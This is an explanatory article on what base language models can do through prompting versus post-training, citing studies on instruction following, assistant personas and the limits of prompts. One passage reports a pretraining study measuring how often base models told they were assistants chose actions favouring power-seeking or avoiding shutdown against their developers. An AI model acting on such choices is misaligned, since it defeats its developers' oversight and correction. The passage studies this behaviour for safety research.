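The Llama 2 base model, from 2023, was 8 points less accurate with an instruction than with demonstrations. The Llama 3.1 base model was equally accurate with both, and the OLMo 2 base model was 13 points more accurate with an instruction. However, the test favoured instructions. Davidson and colleagues chose the best instruction for each model and task from a large pool, and a closing "A:" showed where the answer should go. They also left out several classification datasets because the instructions often failed to specify the answer format.

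Post-training improved OLMo 2's accuracy with instructions by only slightly more than a point, but its instruction vectors became more effective after fine-tuning on written responses, and more effective again after training on preferences between responses. Post-training can therefore change how a model represents an instruction even if the model could already follow it.

A base model can also use a representation that post-training produced. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models, with no instruction in the prompt. In Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, the vectors worked almost as well as in the post-trained models. In the two Llama 3.2 models, they had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. At least in the first three, the base model's later layers could evidently carry out the task once they had the vector.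 Post-training seems to improve how the model forms that vector from the words of the instruction.

If pretraining already connects instructions with suitable answers, a base model should need little further training to follow instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses without their instructions, so the training data didn't show which response belonged to which instruction. They compared its answers with those of a model trained on the same responses paired with their instructions. A judge model rated the response-only model's answers better 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. In the same comparison, the base model's answers won only 2.4% of the time.

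Training on responses alone can work if the base model already ranks the right response above other responses but gives too little probability to responses in general. As an invented example, suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a probability of $2^{-100}$ to a good recipe, $2^{-140}$ to a good answer to a different request, and $2^{-90}$ to another request of the same kind. The model will tend to continue with another request. If training makes every answer $2^{20}$ times more probable relative to other text, the recipe becomes the most probable of the three, even though the training never paired answers with requests.

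Hewitt and colleagues found that the Llama-2-7B base model gave the right response a higher probability than a response to another instruction chosen at random 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version.

Even training on a single narrow task often made the model follow other instructions. Llama-2-7B's win rate rose to 23.7% after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems and to 22.9% after fine-tuning on poems. The poetry model still answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. The model fine-tuned on chess games did not improve and answered almost everything with chess moves.

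In the most direct test for a base model, Hewitt and colleagues left the weights alone and multiplied the model's next-token probabilities by those from a few hand-written rules:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is the next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules make the response more likely to end as it gets longer, penalise tokens already used in the response, and raise or lower the probability of 15 specific tokens by fixed amounts. With these rules, the base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. No rule depends on the content of the instruction, so the connection between the instruction and its answer must come from the base model.

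That connection could come from instruction data in the pretraining mixture, and Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2. So they repeated the training on responses alone with an OLMo model from February 2024. Its developers had not intentionally included instruction data in pretraining. The OLMo model's win rate was 43.7%, almost the same as Llama 2's.

Some newer base models depend less on examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that the Qwen3-8B base model solved 97.7% of school mathematics problems within 20 attempts without examples, and 93.0% with them. Examples still helped a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, raising its result from 56.7% to 73.9%. Allowing 20 attempts makes the test lenient, since a model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would solve 95% of the problems. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*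 (2025) finds that a growing number of developers add instruction data before post-training, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. This may be why the OLMo 2 base model followed instructions so much better than Llama 2's, although Davidson and colleagues did not test that explanation.

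## Can a prompt alone make a base model act as a chat assistant?

A chat assistant answers in a consistent style, declines some requests and keeps track of a conversation over several turns. One can treat all of this as a single task mode, in which the likely continuation of any question is a polite and useful answer. Developers usually keep a model in this mode by changing its weights, but if the model already learned the mode in pretraining, a prompt should be able to elicit it.

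### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Under this "superficial alignment hypothesis", alignment, their term for training a base model to be an assistant, only teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Their wording does not specify how little alignment has to teach, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates the hypothesis in bits.

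If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote or adapted the rest. The prompts were varied, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

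Human raters then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had extra training on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

In tests on a smaller LLaMA model, variety and quality mattered more than quantity. Training on 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange gave more helpful answers than training on 2,000 how-to articles, which suggests that the examples identified a general way of responding. LIMA could also hold a coherent conversation although its training data contained no conversations, and adding 30 handwritten ones greatly improved this ability.

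The 43% figure for LIMA against GPT-4 includes ties, so raters preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA's training also changed the model's weights, so its success is only indirect evidence about what the base model could already do.

### What post-training changes, token by token

Lin and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions more directly. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model chose. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

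The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". The base and chat models usually preferred the same factual words. In one answer, for example, both preferred "Chihuahua" and most of the details of the dog's size. The two models differed most at the beginning of an answer. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

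This test makes agreement more likely by putting the chat model's words into the base model's context. An answer that begins "Thank you for asking! The" is already strong evidence for the assistant mode, so a Bayesian predictor would also agree more with the chat model as the answer went on. The high agreement shows that the base model has something like the assistant mode, but not that the user's question alone would put it in that mode.

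A few changed tokens can also make a large difference. At the average rate, a 250-token answer would contain about 20 tokens outside the base model's top three predictions, and one of them might be the "cannot" that begins a refusal.

Later studies of training for reasoning found equally small changes. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which studied code and mathematics problems, found that 78.9% of tokens were still the base model's top-ranked token after fine-tuning on written solutions, and that reinforcement learning changed fewer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left the probabilities almost unchanged at over 80%, and sometimes over 98%, of positions, yet performance differed significantly. The changes were largest near the beginning and end of a response. Training can therefore change few tokens and still produce a real gain in ability. *What makes Reasoning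 Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than chat style.

### Three examples instead of fine-tuning

If post-training mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt of this kind, called URIAL. It begins with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with example answers. The questions ask about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open in a friendly way, list numbered points where appropriate and end with a short summary. The answer about torture comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives.

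GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples accounted for much of the improvement. With plainly written examples, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Mistral-7B did as well with a different set of three styled examples as with the original set, and Llama-2-70B reached 4.62 with a single styled example. The prompt also raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and a version with eight examples raised it to 4.97.

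However, the scoring suited the prompt, because Lin and colleagues had written its examples to be clear, engaging and safe, and those were three of the six qualities they measured. The prompted models remained weak at coding and mathematics, where style helps less. Lin and colleagues didn't recommend replacing fine-tuning with the prompt in every case.

### A harder test

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on more base models, including the unreleased base version of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.13 with the prompt, compared with 8.00 for its post-trained version. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with the prompt, compared with 8.99 for its post-trained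 version. The next table shows separate scores for the first answer and the follow-up.

| Model | Base with prompt, first answer | Base with prompt, follow-up | Post-trained, first answer | Post-trained, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

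Llama-2-70B, one of the models Lin and colleagues had tested, still came close to its post-trained version. The gap was much wider for Llama-3-70B, mainly because its post-trained version was much better than Llama 2's. With the prompt, the two base models gave first answers of about the same quality. A prompt that supplies only the style of an assistant can match weak post-training, but it doesn't supply whatever made the post-trained Llama 3 better than the post-trained Llama 2.

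Most of the shortfall was on follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this was because each example conversation in the prompt had only one question and one answer. When they extended each example to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding a separate group of three two-turn examples raised it to 6.71, still a full point below the post-trained version. Mistral-7B-v0.2 improved less.

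With more single-turn examples, the score for first answers stopped improving after 10 to 30, while follow-up answers got worse and eventually scored below those of the base model without any examples. Selecting examples carefully worked better than adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search twice. The resulting six examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for first answers from 6.95 to 7.81, not far below the post-trained model's 8.27. But the team chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench, the benchmark that produced these scores, and the improvement on another benchmark was small.

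Fine-tuning on the same data benefited more than prompting from large numbers of examples. With 3 to 30 examples each, prompting gave better first answers than fine-tuning for Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. But fine-tuning also improved follow-up answers, even though the training examples contained no follow-ups. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that a model can infer the style of response from a prompt, but that the signal is too weak for the model to benefit from many more examples.

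### Choosing among the likely tokens

Part of the prompt's apparent success came from how Lin and colleagues generated text from the models. They always chose the most probable token, after lowering the probability of tokens that had already appeared. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with the prompt. The base model scored lower under settings that allowed less probable tokens, whereas the post-trained model scored about the same under all the settings.

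The token comparison helps to explain this, because two models can rank the same token first but give it different probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model gives a total probability of 1% at each position to tokens that would send the answer off course, and that post-training reduces this to 0.1%. Over 200 sampled tokens, the base model has a 13% chance of avoiding all such tokens, and the post-trained model has an 82% chance. This difference doesn't show when the software always takes the most probable token. The hand-written rules of Hewitt and colleagues, which made a base model follow instructions much better, also penalised repetition.

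### Mismatched questions and answers

Min and colleagues had found that random labels in a prompt's examples hardly hurt classification. Zhao and colleagues altered the examples in the prompt to test whether this holds for an assistant. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on first answers without examples, and the table lists its scores with examples.

| Contents of the prompt | 3 examples | 6 examples |
|---|---|---|
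| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| Answers only | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Questions with random answers from the same category | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Questions with one another's answers | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Questions with random answers from other categories | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Questions only | 4.48 | 5.10 |

Answers alone worked nearly as well as three complete examples, so showing the model how an assistant writes accounted for much of the benefit. Questions alone made the model's responses worse, perhaps because it continued them with more questions, as GPT-3 did with the request about the Moon landing.

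Wrong answers did more harm than in classification, especially with six examples. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the answers among the questions, keeping all the same text, the score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. Mistral-7B-v0.2's score fell less, from 7.43 to 5.59. One explanation is that the mismatched pairs are evidence of a document whose answers are unrelated to its questions. In classification, a model that infers this can still pick the right label because there are only a few. An open question has countless irrelevant answers, so even a moderate loss of confidence in the right kind of answer could ruin the response.

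### Newer base models and assistant text on the web

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer base models have probably read more text by and about assistants. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* found significant signs of AI authorship in 9% of a random sample of English-language web pages from June 2026, a trend that began with ChatGPT's release. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that even base models such as Llama and Mistral might have been trained on other models' outputs. Some developers add such text deliberately. According to Liu and colleagues, Alibaba used question-and-answer data from a chat model when pretraining Qwen2.5-Math.

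A base model can look more capable if its training data included text resembling the task. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) reports that base models trained after November 2023 beat older ones on benchmarks even with the same amount of pretraining compute. The advantage vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task data, so the newer models had probably just seen more text resembling the tests. Similarly, the Qwen2.5 models may answer bare questions without a template because they saw text resembling assistant conversations in pretraining.

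DeepSeek-V3-Base, which Liu and colleagues call a nearly pure base model, needs more of a prompt. The template that helped describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons before answering. With this template, some of the model's responses contained remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking", which people had associated with reinforcement learning.

A shorter description is less reliable. *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant*, an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gave the DeepSeek v3.1 base model one line introducing a conversation between a human and GPT-5, Claude-5 or Grok-5. Of the 50 continuations for each name, many were incoherent, and some turned into stories or excerpts from papers. Others were recognisable chats in which the assistant explained pendulums or helped with code, but the line did not determine the assistant's character.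 In some chats the assistant denied having feelings, while in others it claimed to be conscious or became a villain.

A base model may also fail to handle the exact chat format that its post-trained version uses. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when the prompt contained the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, so the researchers had to use a plain request to answer the question. So even a base model from a family trained on much question-and-answer text may need the task described in ordinary words.

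None of this directly shows that assistant transcripts in the pretraining data make the assistant mode easier to reach. Showing that would require pretraining two models on data that differs only in those transcripts, then giving both the same prompts. The closest experiment is about how the assistant behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data mixtures that differed in their content about AI. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which served aims such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown against its developers' wishes.

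| Text about AI in the pretraining mixture | Bad choices, topics covered by added text | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The same prompt therefore produced very different assistants, depending on what the model had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. Tice and colleagues still got most of the improvement from the stories of good behaviour when they added them only in the last tenth of training. Differences also persisted after identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on these stories made the bad choice 9% of the time, and the one trained on ordinary web text did so 34% of the time. But these were multiple-choice questions,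 a format included in the models' pretraining, so the results are weak evidence about open conversation.

### The assistant as a character

These results fit the account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which treats the assistant as one of many characters a base model can write. On this account, a model has to learn how different people and fictional characters behave in order to predict stories, speeches and forum posts. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The paper calls a base model a rudimentary assistant because it can already continue a transcript of a helpful assistant.

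In the Bayesian account, the characters take the place of the sources. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the probability of the next message $u$ in a conversation $c$ as

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

where $z$ stands for the speaker, including the speaker's beliefs, mood and aims. In a base model, everything in the conversation is evidence about $z$. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of $c$, so the assistant sounds the same whoever is talking to it.

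That flexibility makes base models better at imitating human users. In tests on pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, the base models predicted people's messages more accurately and wrote more varied ones. But they sometimes wrote messages that didn't belong in the conversation, and over long conversations they could lose track of the speaker's state. The same weakness might contribute to base models' poor follow-up answers on MT-Bench, where the model has to keep acting as the same assistant after each new message.

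### The Assistant Axis in base models

The internal activations of base models suggest that something like the Assistant exists before post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) first had post-trained models answer questions both as themselves and in hundreds of roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard. They averaged the residual stream over the answers for each role, then subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the answers the models gave as themselves. The resulting vector, the Assistant Axis, points from the roles towards the model's usual character.

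Lu and colleagues then took this vector from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the residual streams of the base models. They prompted the base models with the beginnings of self-descriptions, such as "My job is to", that did not specify the speaker. With the vector added, the continuations more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. Continuations of "I would describe myself as" more often used words like "friendly" and "helpful".

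A direction taken from a post-trained assistant thus already corresponds to helpful people in the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from such human characters and becomes associated with being an AI during post-training. Base models can still produce AI characters, as DeepSeek's invented chats show, but nothing in this experiment's self-descriptions prompted the models to write about an AI.

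In another test, Lu and colleagues had the Gemma base model read answers that the post-trained version had written in various roles. The main directions along which the characters differed were nearly identical in the two models. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them. It is weaker evidence that the base model would produce them, because both models processed the same text.

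### How much does selection explain?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Most features that researchers have identified in post-trained models also exist in the base models, but some are new, including features for refusals and for questions about the model's emotions. In one study they cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret, in which case this evidence would exaggerate how much post-training reuses the base model's features.

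When Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, received "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued with the code of a data file in which such a line might appear. So post-training had not removed the model's ability to continue web text, and even a fully trained assistant needed the right format to act as one.

In another experiment, a user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, one of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly prefers. The text stops during the user's turn, just before the result. In one example, where heads led to the preferred task, Claude gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The base model typically gave each side about 50%. If post-training had only selected a character for the assistant's turns, it should not have changed the prediction of the user's coin flip. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits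 may also affect text outside its turns, but they also consider whether the network itself has acquired preferences.

They expect the case that post-training only selects a character learned in pretraining to weaken as developers do more post-training, since the model will have more opportunity to learn behaviour that no character in its pretraining text had.

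## Which tasks can a prompt not reach?

If post-training teaches an assistant a behaviour that never appeared in its pretraining text, a prompt may be unable to bring it out in the base model. In the Bayesian account, a prompt can shift weight between tasks but can't give any to a task whose prior is zero.

Genewein and colleagues worked out what this means for an ideal predictor with a prompt made of ordinary tokens. If the target is a single task $\tau^*$ from the pretraining mixture, a long enough prompt $s$ can make the predictor nearly optimal for it:

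$$\xi(x \mid s) \approx P(x \mid \tau^*) \quad \text{if } P(\tau^*) > 0$$

A prompt is not guaranteed to reach a target that is itself a mixture of tasks, because the predictor should then keep giving weight to several tasks until it sees more text. It is also not guaranteed to reach a target that requires behaviour unlike that of every pretraining task. A target that differs from the pretraining tasks only in the value of a familiar quantity does not count as unlike them. For example, a network trained on coins with biases from across the full range can predict flips of a coin whose exact bias never came up in training.

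### A mixture of two coins

Suppose each pretraining sequence consists of flips of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In the target task, each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, one that lands on heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. A good predictor for this task starts at a 50% chance of heads and moves close to either 20% or 80% after a few flips.

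To turn the pretrained predictor into this one, a prompt would have to leave a posterior with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. After a prompt with $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior over the bias $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid h, t) \propto \tau^{h}(1-\tau)^{t}$$

Its logarithm is $h \log \tau + t \log(1-\tau)$ plus a constant. Neither term curves upwards, so their sum can't have two peaks. More flips only narrow the single peak. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails has the right average, but it makes the predictor confident that the coin is fair.

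The table compares the probability of heads on the next flip assigned by the ideal predictor for the two coins with that assigned by the pretrained predictor, which estimates the bias by counting.

| New flips seen | Ideal for the two coins | Pretrained, no prompt | Pretrained, prompt of 10 heads and 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 heads | 76% | 75% | 54% |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 76% | 58% | 53% |
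| 8 heads, 2 tails | 80% | 75% | 59% |

The prompt makes the predictions worse because it slows the predictor's response to new flips. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) searched all prompts of up to 100 flips for this target and found that the best one was empty. A prompt did help when the two coins were more alike. With biases of 0.4 and 0.6, the best prompt had 11 heads and 11 tails, which narrows the single peak to roughly the range that contains both biases.

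The result depends on the pretraining mixture. If pretraining had used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both equally likely. Genewein and colleagues also describe pretraining mixtures in which a prompt can produce any target they choose. In one, each document is a series of longer and longer stretches, each sampled afresh from the same target distribution. A prompt with several stretches then shows that the coin changes between them. Web text may contain something similar, such as a collection of letters by two correspondents, so the coin result doesn't rule out prompting a base model to predict a mixture.

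One could also describe the mixture in words. The coin experiments don't cover this, because their only tokens are heads and tails. But Gupta and colleagues found that base models mostly ignored a coin's stated bias, so these models may not use a description of the mixture well either.

### The best prompt may not look like the task

Even when a prompt can reach a task, a typical example of the task may not be the best prompt. In another of Wenliang and colleagues' experiments, pretraining used two equally common coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.7, and the target was the 0.7 coin. The best ten-flip prompt has ten heads, although a typical sequence from that coin has seven heads and three tails.

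Counting the evidence in bits explains this. A head is 3.5 times as probable with the 0.7 coin as with the 0.2 coin, so it adds $\log_2 3.5 \approx 1.81$ bits in favour of the 0.7 coin. A tail has probability 0.3 with the 0.7 coin and 0.8 with the 0.2 coin, so it subtracts $\log_2(0.8/0.3) \approx 1.42$ bits. The prompt with ten heads therefore provides 18.1 bits, which gives odds of about 276,000 to 1 in favour of the right coin. The prompt with seven heads and three tails provides only 8.4 bits, or odds of about 340 to 1.

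The 0.7 coin would produce ten heads in a row only 3% of the time. Its flips supply 0.84 bits of evidence each on average, so about 22 typical flips would match the ten heads. The all-heads prompt works because the predictor only has to choose between two coins of known bias.

If every bias had been equally common in pretraining, ten heads would be a bad prompt, because the predictor would estimate the bias at 11/12. Wenliang and colleagues found that with that mixture, the best prompt of up to ten flips for predicting the next ten flips has seven heads and three tails. Someone who knows the task but not the pretraining mixture can't tell which of the two prompts to use.

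The mixture of 0.2 and 0.7 coins also shows what happens with a task outside pretraining, such as predicting a 0.6 coin. Two heads and a tail bring the predicted chance of heads on the next flip to 61%, which is nearly right. But each new flip from the 0.6 coin adds about half a bit of evidence, on average, for the 0.7 coin over the 0.2 coin. The prediction soon settles at 70%, which a prompt can delay but not prevent. The average loss is then 0.033 bits per flip higher than it would be with a prediction of 60%.

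Expert demonstrations can be inefficient for the same reason. Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on records of players of different skill levels choosing between two slot machines. Each record showed eight choices on one pair of machines, then 300 choices by the same player on a new pair. The best prompt for high winnings on the new pair showed one loss on one machine followed by a run of wins on the other. It led to higher winnings than demonstrations by the most skilled player, which had to be about four times as long to match it.

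This prompt is strong evidence of a skilled player, because the player stays with an obviously better machine, whereas unskilled players choose at random. The prompt shows almost no exploration, so it seems to teach little about how to play. But the predictor had already learned how skilled players behave, so the prompt only had to indicate which kind of player to imitate.

### Finding the best prompt

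Researchers can try every short prompt when there are only two possible tokens, but the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best prompt for a given transformer is NP-hard, even if the prompt's length is limited. This means no method can find it quickly in every case unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. A suitable prompt may therefore exist that no one can find.

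Limited data make the best prompts harder to find. Wenliang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and a small Gemma 3 base model on film reviews, then tested a large set of candidate prompts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro to find those that best predicted positive or negative reviews. The best prompts averaged about three words. For GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best for both kinds of review. They needed about 1,700 reviews for an even chance of identifying one of the best prompts, whereas methods for optimising prompts typically use about 200. If an odd prompt scores best, the result may therefore reflect the particular sample of reviews rather than anything about the model.

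### How much a prompt can specify

A prompt of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ can take at most $V^L$ forms, so it can carry at most $L \log_2 V$ bits. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of count to prove that, for any transformer and question, there are some long answers that no much shorter prompt can make probable. Most of these answers would be arbitrary strings. A short prompt can still produce a long and useful answer if the model already gives that answer a reasonable probability.

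They also prove that as a prompt gets extremely long, the question receives so small a share of the attention that the model gives almost the same answer to every question with the same length and last token. The prompt length at which this happens depends on the model and could be far beyond what it can process in practice. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of input-output pairs a transformer can reliably memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

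A soft prompt is a prefix of vectors trained by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The vectors take the place of token embeddings but need not match any token, so soft prompts are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found that the 32,000 possible one-token prompts gave 24,426 different continuations from the LLaMA-7B base model. Varying a single vector in the same position gave at least 46,812 different ten-token continuations.

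Genewein and colleagues compared prompts made of coin flips with prompts made of trained vectors, using small networks pretrained on coins of every bias. The task was to predict flips of a single coin with a bias of 0.2, and every prompt had six positions. None of the 64 possible sequences of flips made the networks optimal, because even an ideal predictor is still uncertain about the bias after six flips and keeps changing its estimate. Six trained vectors made both a transformer and an LSTM optimal, and the predictions remained good for 200 flips although the training used only 50.

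Each vector had 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the soft prompt's six vectors could hold $6 \times 128 \times 16 = 12{,}288$ bits, compared with 6 bits for six coin flips. The task may need only a small part of that capacity. The vectors could apparently put the network into a state that would otherwise take many more flips to reach.

But soft prompts, even with 25 vectors, did not make the pretrained networks optimal for the mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, although they did improve the predictions. The proof about single peaks doesn't strictly apply here, because no coin could have produced the trained vectors. Still, the networks had trouble with the same target as the ideal predictor.

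### Soft prompts for untrained networks

Soft prompts also worked on an untrained transformer with random weights. With a six-vector prompt, it came close to the ideal predictor for the two-coin mixture and for coins of every bias. Its predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips, the length used to train the prompt. Soft prompts hardly improved an untrained LSTM.

The random transformer had no pretraining, so its behavior on the coin task must have come from training the prompt on 256,000 sequences and from the computations that random weights happen to provide. A successful soft prompt therefore isn't enough to show that a pretrained model already knew the task.

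On language tasks, random weights seem much less useful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes for a randomly initialised GPT-2, and they barely beat the baseline of always giving the most common label. Prefixes for the pretrained model did far better.

### Old skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues studied prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer and can therefore do anything that a soft prompt or a token prompt can. A prefix scales down what an attention head reads from the other tokens and adds a contribution of its own, as demonstrations do in Xiong, Sinha and colleagues' work on task operators. With a one-vector prefix, that contribution points in the same direction whatever the input. The prefix also can't change how the head divides its remaining attention among the other tokens. If a head gives three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention, a prefix that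 takes half of the attention leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%.

Petrov and colleagues tested what this prevents by training small transformers on a few tasks with lists of digits, then trying to teach them new tasks.

| Pretraining tasks | New task | Prefix tuning | Weight tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% | 85% |
| Sorting both ways, adding 1, adding 2 | Sorting in ascending order, then adding 1 | 93% | – |
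| Sorting both ways, adding 1, adding 2 | Replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs | 0% | 92% |

The network in the first row had a single attention head, which had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Sorting in descending order requires it to attend to the largest first, and a prefix can't make it do so. When a network had learned four tasks in pretraining, a one-vector prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. Prefixes could also combine two learned skills, but they couldn't teach the network to count repeated digits.

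The prefix failed at the counting task because of where its trained numbers acted in the network, not because it had too few of them. The weight tuning in the last row trained exactly as many numbers, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a compact correction to some of the weight matrices.

This limit applies to one layer at a time. A prefix changes the output of the first layer, which is the input to the second, so it can indirectly change the second layer's attention pattern. Petrov and colleagues show that this effect is more restricted than changing the weights, but they don't prove that a deep network can't learn a new task this way. They also leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

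A base model's pretraining data includes lists sorted in both directions and examples of many other procedures, so a task that was new to these small networks may not be new to it. Even when a mapping is new, the procedure it needs may not be, as with Wessel's patterns of arbitrary words. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as substantially new for the largest models is hard to say, because nobody knows their pretraining distribution in enough detail. Prompts should fail most clearly on tasks that need a procedure the model doesn't have and can't assemble from others.

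### Why some prompts can approximate any function

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that some transformers, with weights chosen for the proof, can approximate any function in a broad class if given the right soft prompt. Under mild assumptions about the weights, the same paper also constructs small datasets that a given one-layer transformer cannot learn with a soft prompt of any length.

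Petrov and colleagues later proved their own universality result. They explain that it is consistent with their earlier limits because the specially built transformer never has to change its attention pattern. In their simplest construction, the soft prompt contains a table of answers and the network looks up the right entry.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that the weights need not be special. With probability 1, a one-layer attention network with random weights has a soft prompt that makes it approximate any sufficiently smooth function. Their prompt has one vector for each of $n$ example points $x_i$ with known values $y_i$. It makes the network compute approximately

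$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

This is a weighted average of the known values. Points near the new input $x$ count most, and $h$ sets how quickly a point's influence falls with distance. Attention weights are also exponentials divided by their sum, so with the right query and key vectors they can match the weights in this average. Here the prompt supplies the function's values, and the network only interpolates between them.

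Such a prompt can become very long. If the inputs vary in ten independent directions, halving the guaranteed error takes about 64 times as many vectors, even for functions whose slope is bounded. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), the prompt instead describes a neural network that a suitably built transformer imitates, but this prompt also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Meyer and colleagues calculated that another published construction would need a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two short input-output pairs.

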